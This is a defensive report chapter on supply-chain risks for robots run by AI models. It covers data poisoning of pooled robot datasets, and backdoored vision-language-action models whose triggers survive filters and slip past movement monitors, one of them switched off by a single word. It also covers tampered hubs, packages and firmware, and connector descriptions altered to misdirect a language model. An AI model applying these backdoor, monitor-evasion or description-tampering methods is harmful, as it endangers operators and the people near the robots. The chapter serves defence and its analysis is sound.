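Other results suggest that very small amounts of poisoned data do not always work. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that two earlier attacks did not work reliably when 2% of the episodes were poisoned. The paper's own attacks used 20%. An operator should take the possibility of three harmful episodes seriously, but three is not a general threshold.

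### What this means for pooled robot data

The LeRobot community collection had 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes when Bühler and Schutera estimated what an attack on it would take. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 1%, that would be about 230 episodes. The average dataset has about 48 episodes, so five uploads of that size would be enough. This takes much less effort than the percentage suggests, especially because the attacker can make the poisoned episodes by editing existing ones.

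If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of poisoned episodes, the pool's size gives no protection, and far fewer might be enough. Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples worked on models of very different sizes. Nobody has shown that robot models behave the same way, and Bühler and Schutera did not test their estimate on the full collection.

A backdoor planted by poisoning a pretraining pool also has to survive the user's fine-tuning. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a simple visual trigger planted this way scored only 7.8% after fine-tuning. Someone who contributes poisoned data cannot choose which parts of the model store the backdoor, as an attacker using INFUSE can. The risk is probably greater for a team that fine-tunes directly on someone else's small dataset and then installs the resulting model, because no clean training follows.

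Screening can catch crudely poisoned data. The poisoned episodes in the Lego experiment show a frozen image and a single joint position for 15 seconds, so a program could find them by looking for recordings in which nothing moves. An episode in which a real arm smoothly picks up a part and drops it would be much harder to identify as poisoned, since honest contributors also record failures. A pool's maintainers could limit how many episodes they accept from one new contributor and compare each dataset with others for the same task.

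If a laboratory finds poisoned episodes after training a model, deleting them protects only future models. The existing model's weights do not change, so the laboratory has to retrain the model and tell everyone who downloaded it.

### Looking for a backdoor before installation

An operator who tests the arm on ordinary crates will probably find a backdoor only if the trigger happens to appear. If it is present in a share p of test scenes, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent scenes is

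1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of 60 scenes has about a 95% chance of including an object found in one scene in 20, but only a 6% chance of including one found in one scene in 1,000. Choosing a rare object therefore helps an attacker avoid discovery. The operator can improve the chance of finding it by deliberately varying the objects, instructions and starting positions, and investigating any sudden change in behaviour. These tests should take place inside a safety cage, since a successful one may make the arm move violently.

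Filters on the model's inputs have had mixed results. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten most unusual words from each prompt, which cut the word trigger's success rate from 100% to 24%. The filter also lowered normal accuracy from 74% to 64% and made each decision take almost eight times as long. It barely affected the scene trigger, which contains no strange words.

For VLAs, researchers have tried to blur out the trigger by compressing the images or adding noise. INFUSE and BadVLA each still averaged scores above 87% under the strongest settings tested. This makes sense when the trigger is a mug, which is still recognizable when blurred. Zhou and colleagues also reset up to 20% of the model's parts to remove suspicious changes, but INFUSE's score only fell to 90.4%.

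Monitoring the robot's movements looks more promising. Syeda and Elmahallawy designed backdoors that one word in the instruction activates and another suppresses, even while the physical trigger is present. An investigator who recreated the scene without the right word might see nothing wrong. Their two main versions succeeded on 63% to 71% of recorded test images, and one detector of unusual movements caught them only 1% to 18% of the time. Two other tests of the model's behaviour flagged both versions, but they used inputs that already contained the trigger. They could therefore raise an alarm during an attack but would not find an unknown trigger beforehand.

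Comparing the behavior of robots in a team may not reveal tampering if they all run the same weights. Three arms with the same backdoor would behave the same way when shown the mug that triggers it. A different model, or conventional software with fixed limits on speed and area, gives a more independent check, although those limits would not stop an arm from dropping a crate inside its permitted area.

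### The wrong model under a familiar name

A model's address on a hub usually consists of an account name and a model name. An attacker can register an account name that differs by one letter from a well-known laboratory's and upload a tampered copy of the laboratory's model. Attackers can also upload tampered conversions of a model. Users often want a smaller version that fits on a robot's computer, and a stranger may upload one before the laboratory does.

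A model's address can also pass to a new owner. Suppose the arm's setup program downloads its model by name, and the laboratory later closes its hub account. If the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can upload a different model under it. The next arm the warehouse sets up would install that model, even though nobody at the warehouse had changed anything. A hub can prevent this by permanently retiring old names.

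An attacker who steals a publisher's password can upload tampered files without using a misleading name, and one who breaks into the hub could replace the files of many publishers. Download counts and good reviews offer little protection in either case, because they refer to the version before the tampering. They also don't protect against BALD, in which the attacker publishes openly and attracts users with a model that works.

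### Pinned versions, signatures and provenance records

The operator can prevent silent replacement by pinning a version. The setup program then requests one exact version instead of the newest files and checks its hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, changing even one weight changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is believed to be infeasible. The pin should cover the weights, the settings and any custom code.

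If the operator pins a version of the model that has already been tampered with, every new arm will receive the tampered copy. The operator also has to update the pin whenever the publisher fixes a problem, and repeat the safety tests each time.

A digital signature lets the operator check who published the files. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The operator checks the signature, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. This exposes a look-alike account, provided the operator got the public key from the real laboratory and not from the download page.

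A signature shows that a model's files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but not that the training was clean. If a laboratory unknowingly trains on poisoned episodes, the files it signs will contain the backdoor.

A provenance record lists the datasets, base model, training code and people or companies involved in making a model, preferably with a hash for each file. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the operator can find out whether the warehouse arm's model was trained on it. The record can be false or incomplete, so it is more useful when someone other than the publisher has checked it.

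| Problem | Pinned version | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief replaces the files on the hub | Blocks the new files | Blocks them if the private key is safe | Little help |
| A look-alike account offers a tampered copy | No help if the operator pins that copy | Exposes it if the operator has the real public key | Little help, since the attacker can copy it |
| A contributor poisons the training data | No help | No help | Helps to trace affected models |
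| The publisher inserts a backdoor | No help | No help | Helps only if someone independent checks the training |

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore their hash, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches. The warehouse or its contractor should sign the new files and record which base model and episodes went into them. The arm's computer should then check the new signature every time it loads the model, because someone could alter the copy after installation. An attacker with full control of that computer could switch off the check, so the check should be part of the protected start-up process.

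Liu and colleagues recommend further checks on the weights, including searching for triggers, comparing a model with other versions and testing whether unwanted behaviour persists after fine-tuning. The comparison is easiest when the operator has a trusted original. If a contractor claims to have trained only the part that produces movements, for example, the part that processes images should be identical to the laboratory's release. A difference would be a good reason not to install the model until the contractor had explained it, though it would not prove that the contractor had inserted a backdoor.

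## Software packages, firmware and updates

The operator also has to trust the software that loads and checks the warehouse arm's model, and all the other software on the robots and the edge server. An attacker who tampers with the right piece of it can steal the robots' keys or move their motors, even if the operator has checked the model carefully.

The table lists what a robot team typically installs. A container bundles a program with the libraries and settings it needs.

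| Component | Who publishes it | Usual check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS packages | The ROS project, from code by many authors | The project's signature | Run the robot's programs; installation scripts have full system rights |
| System libraries | The maker of the operating system | The maker's signature | Affect every program that uses them |
| Python libraries | Anyone with an account on the Python Package Index (PyPI) | A hash, if the operator recorded one | Read the data and keys of the program that loads them |
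| Containers | Anyone with an account on a site such as Docker Hub | A hash or signature, if the operator asks for one | Use the cameras, motors and network the operator connects to them |
| Library for reaching the cloud model | The model's provider or an open-source project | Same as other Python libraries | Read every prompt, every plan and the account key |
| Connector between a language model and ROS | Often a small open-source project | Same as other Python libraries | Call any ROS function its permissions allow |
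| Drivers | The maker of the camera, scanner or motor | Sometimes the maker's signature | Control the device, and sometimes the whole computer |
| Firmware | The robot's maker | The maker's signature, if the robot checks it | Control the part it runs on, including the motors |

### The 2019 break-in at the ROS build servers

Most operators install prebuilt ROS packages. The project's servers build the packages from source code and sign them with a private key, and the robot's installation tool rejects packages without a valid signature. This check protects robots only while the build servers are secure.

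In 2019 an intruder got into the server that built packages for ROS 1. The intruder gained enough access to take the signing key and publish packages, as the maintainer gerkey explains in *Security issue on ROS build farm*. The maintainers had no evidence of either but could not rule them out. They believed the intruder had used a flaw in a plugin for Jenkins, the program that managed the builds, and was probably just looking for computing power to hijack.

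The maintainers replaced the key for both ROS 1 and ROS 2, which had shared it. They also rebuilt all the packages for four ROS 1 releases. They moved older, unsupported releases to an archive without rebuilding them and left users to judge the risk.

Replacing a signing key protects a robot only once the robot stops trusting the old key. CNCF TAG Security's *Security issue on ROS build farm*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, notes that users had to change the keys by hand and update the files they used to build containers. If an attacker had copied the old key, any robot whose owner missed the announcement would have kept accepting packages the attacker signed. The attacker would still have needed a way to deliver them, for example by impersonating the download server on the robot's network.

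Keys that expire limit this risk but can interrupt updates. When a ROS key expired in 2021, installation tools treated the official packages as unsigned and refused to update, as the error messages in *ROS GPG Key Expiration Incident* show. The maintainers' *Post-mortem* proposed a physically secured root key that would authorise separate, regularly replaced keys for each package server. Anyone who stole one of those keys could misuse it on only one server and for a limited time.

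### Packages that get around DDS security

A tampered package can defeat SROS2 without breaking its encryption. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, altered the SROS2 tools and packaged them as an unofficial distributor might. The tools seemed to work normally but sent the attacker copies of the keys whenever the operator created them.

The researchers tested this on a QCar2, a small self-driving research vehicle, on a route with four stop signs. The attacker's computer could not see any protected topics without the keys, but with them it joined the network as a trusted member and published false data 60 times a second. It could make the vehicle brake on a clear road, accelerate into a crash, or miss a stop sign that the false data showed as still 5 metres away. The researchers ran each attack only once, so the results show that the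 attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

An operator can prevent this theft by creating the keys on a computer with no network connection. If the stolen files include the certificate authority's private key, the operator needs a new authority and new certificates for the whole team.

A tampered container can falsify data before DDS protects it, without touching the keys. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used an ordinary Linux setting that loads an extra library into a program before its usual ones. Their library changed messages on the way from the ROS program to DDS, which then encrypted and authenticated the false data. The official ROS files stayed the same, so checking their hashes would not reveal the attack.

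In the test, the attacker steered a real Franka arm while a simulated arm did the assigned job. The extra library replaced the real arm's data with the simulated arm's. The operator's display had no other source of information, and it showed the normal task in all 100 runs with SROS2 and all 100 without. The false data also fooled an AI-based detector 87% of the time.

This attack also weakens defences that rely on evidence from a robot, because the robot's scan can be false even when its planner has not been compromised. But Shen and colleagues assume no independent sensor monitors the arm. A ceiling camera connected to a separate computer could expose the mismatch.

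The team also counted downloads of 4,429 ROS-related containers. Well-known verified publishers accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million downloads, and about 4,400 other containers made up the remaining 7.6 million. The count is not evidence that those containers are malicious. It also doesn't measure how many robots use them, because automated systems may download the same container many times.

### The LiteLLM compromise

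The edge server needs a library to send prompts to the cloud model. LiteLLM is a popular choice because it lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used credentials stolen through it to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The malicious code searched for cloud account keys, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other computers. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack, says that in one version the code was in a file that Python runs automatically, so a program could trigger it without using LiteLLM.

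PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the package. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer time is probably more reliable, because PyPI hosted the files and imposed the block.

The downloads also give a rough idea of how many users take whatever version is newest:

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 downloads a minute

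Based on LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, roughly 46% of downloads fetched a malicious version. PyPI puts the share at 40% to 50%. Users who had pinned an older version were safe, as were those who used LiteLLM's official container, which also pins its libraries.

If the warehouse's edge server had updated LiteLLM that morning, the attackers could have stolen the server's account key for the cloud model and any keys it used to sign commands for robots A, B and C. LiteLLM advises affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, so the operator would have had to replace the keys the robots trust as well as remove the library.

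A model provider's own libraries can also be compromised. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) describes an attack on 11 May that tampered with more than 170 packages, including Mistral AI's official libraries for accessing its models.

The security firm VicOne warns in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* that a similar attack could put a backdoored model into a trusted firmware update. Nobody seems to have reported a real case.

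### Connectors that let a model call ROS functions

A language model only produces text, so a connector has to turn its replies into ROS messages. The connector first gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the values it takes. If the model's reply calls "go to bay" with the value 2, the connector checks the call and sends the corresponding ROS command.

A function that accepts only bays 1 to 3 limits the damage a misled model can do, but a general function that publishes on any topic could send wheel commands or false positions. General functions are convenient for developers because one connector works on every robot, but a warehouse rarely needs them. The connector should have its own SROS2 enclave with permission only for the topics it uses. Connecting through Rosbridge with its default settings would leave the robots open to anyone who could reach that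 gateway.

The descriptions also need protection, because the model reads them as part of its prompt. An attacker who changes the description of "go to bay" to say that bay 3 replaces bay 2 can misdirect crates without changing any code that moves the robot. The operator should review changes to this text as carefully as changes to the code.

Connectors can also install compromised libraries. LiteLLM warned that connectors and other tools for language models might have installed malicious versions of its library for some users who had not chosen it themselves.

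### A package that sabotages industrial machines

There seems to be no public report of a malicious package aimed at ROS developers. The closest known case targeted people who program Siemens industrial controllers, which run factory machinery. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Kush Pandya, 2025) describes Sharp7Extend, a package with a name similar to the genuine Sharp7 library. It contained a complete working copy of Sharp7, so it did what developers expected.

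It also contained two kinds of sabotage. Certain calls to the controller had a 20% chance of crashing the program. From 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, 80% of write commands failed without an error message, so the program would report that it had changed a machine's setting when it had not.

The crashes could partly hide the failed writes. A program that made ten of the affected calls a minute would crash after about 30 seconds on average, and each restart would reset the delay before writes began to fail. The failed writes would therefore mainly affect programs that rarely made such calls, for example only when connecting to the controller.

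Sharp7Extend and eight related packages had 9,488 downloads in total. Their publisher uploaded them in 2023 and 2024, but the security firm Socket, where Pandya works, did not report them until November 2025. A short acceptance test could easily have missed the failed writes. Operators are more likely to catch this kind of sabotage if they read each important setting back from the machine, preferably with separate software.

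### What a software bill of materials misses

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product, usually with each one's name, version and supplier. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, an operator with up-to-date SBOMs could have searched them for the two malicious versions instead of inspecting every machine. SBOMs are most useful when they include indirect dependencies, the libraries that other libraries need.

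An SBOM lists components but does not show whether they are safe. Sharp7Extend would have appeared under its own name and looked like a normal library. The attack by Shen and colleagues depends on a setting that loads an extra library, and an SBOM normally does not record such settings. The list also becomes outdated if a robot later downloads new libraries.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) for a robot run by a language model may omit some of the most important parts, including the model's weights, its standing prompt, the connector's function descriptions and the robot's speed limits. Newer SBOM formats can describe models, but someone still has to enter the information. A cloud model is harder to record because the provider can change it without changing any file in the warehouse. The operator can at least record the model version the provider reports and keep a hash of the prompt and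 settings used with it.

### A safe update, step by step

Suppose the maker of robot B has fixed a flaw in the robot's motor software. The maker builds a complete system image, computes its hash, and signs the hash together with the version number and the robot models the image is for. The private key should stay in a protected device that signs images without revealing the key.

Robot B downloads the image and checks its signature using a public key already stored on the robot. Encrypting the image can't replace signing it, because anyone with the encryption key could make a false image. B should also check a recent signed statement of which version is current. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the connection could hide the update and leave B with the old flaw.

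B then installs the image in a spare section of its storage and keeps the old version available. It should do this at its charging station, carrying no load and with its motors disabled.

When B restarts, a small program that nobody can change checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. Secure boot often leaves out ROS, the cryptographic library and the settings, but these need to be checked too.

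An old image still has a valid signature, so an attacker might try to reinstall one with a known flaw. To prevent this, B stores a minimum version number in protected memory and accepts an image only if

signature is valid, and version number ≥ stored minimum

B should not raise the minimum until the new version has passed its tests. Otherwise, B can't return to the old version if the new one fails.

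The tests must check that the computer starts from the new image, B, and that the robot then stops on command, obeys its speed limit and reports its position correctly. If a test fails, the robot should automatically restart from the old image. A robot that cannot start either image needs a recovery method that also checks signatures, because an attacker could use an unprotected one to avoid all the other checks.

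The maker should release the update in stages, perhaps to 1% of its robots first. If it has 10,000 robots, the first stage covers 100, which is enough to reveal many common faults before the rest are updated. The warehouse can do the same by updating B a few days before A and C. The warehouse has to check that the robots can still work together, because an update that changes the format of B's position reports could prevent A and C from tracking B.

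### What a stolen signing key defeats

A thief who has the maker's private key can sign a malicious image with a very high version number, and B will accept the signature. The checks at start-up will also pass if they rely on the same key. B's tests don't protect it either, because the malicious software can report that everything works.

Protection against old versions can help the thief. Once the malicious image raises B's stored minimum version number, B rejects the maker's genuine images until the maker issues one with a higher number. If the thief sets the minimum to the largest number B can store, a technician might have to repair the robot by hand.

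Staged release still limits the damage if the thief has the key but does not control the download server. In the ROS break-in, the intruder had access to both. Makers can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from two keys, kept in different places by different people. They can also publish a log of every image they release, so that anyone can spot an image that isn't in it.

An attacker who controls the build server may not need to steal the signing key, because the maker will sign whatever the server produces. To address this problem, Sakib and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which someone else builds the same source code on a separate computer and checks that the two results are identical. A difference suggests that someone has tampered with one of the computers, but the comparison cannot detect malicious code that was already in the source.

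### Why operators postpone updates

An operator with three working robots has good reasons to be cautious about updates. Each robot has to stop work during installation and testing, and a change to the motor software may require repeating safety tests. An update can also remove something the operator needs. For example, one version of LeRobot dropped support for an older NVIDIA model.

Waiting briefly before installing new versions can also improve security. PyPI recommends that developers consider a "cooldown", which makes the installation tool ignore versions published in, for example, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM versions and from a similar attack on the telnyx package, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would not have stopped Sharp7Extend, which was available for at least ten months before anyone reported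 it. Cooldowns also work less well if everyone uses them, because attacks like the one on LiteLLM may be discovered only when someone installs the new version.

Delaying the fix for a known flaw gives attackers more time, so PyPI advises users to install urgent security fixes without a cooldown. The warehouse could wait a few days before installing ordinary updates, but it could test a fix for a serious flaw on one robot the same day. If the robots can't stop work, the operator can isolate them from other networks until the next break.

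The operator often has no update to install. In the robot-hacking manual *RHM 0.4*, Mayoral-Vilches (2022) writes that makers leave flaws unrepaired for several years on average. The manual's introduction gives no data for this, and Unitree and SharkNinja fixed their cloud flaws within months. In his later thesis, Mayoral-Vilches argues that makers avoid responsibility for security and pass it to their customers. New European rules give makers more of that responsibility.

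### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network, including ordinary commercial robots. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, it entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report certain security problems began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. Companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily before then, according to *Get Ready* by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026).

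Makers now have to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers send these reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. A regulation from December 2025 sets conditions for delaying the reports' circulation, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

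Many of the robot flaws described earlier would probably not trigger this duty. The law firm Freshfields explains that a flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers' tests on their own robots, such as Laflamme's, do not meet that definition. A maker that never searches its records for attacks may also find little to report. A break-in like the one at the ROS build servers would be more likely to trigger the duty, because an incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code in the product.

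From December 2027, makers selling in the EU will have to design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. That may not be long enough for a warehouse robot that stays in use for ten years. Makers will also need a software bill of materials (SBOM), but it only has to cover the product's direct dependencies. If a connector installed LiteLLM on a robot, the SBOM might not list LiteLLM.

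The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which deals with physical safety, applies from January 2027. Makers will have to protect safety-critical software and settings from accidental or deliberate corruption, and their machines will have to record changes to that software. A robot that lets any installed package raise its speed limit would probably not comply.

Some US measures depend on where a robot comes from. Federal agencies face restrictions on buying drones from certain foreign makers. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new foreign-made drone models, but it did not ban models it had already approved. These measures could reduce the risk of a foreign government pressuring a maker. They do little about compromised packages, because an American robot can install the same libraries and containers as a Chinese one.
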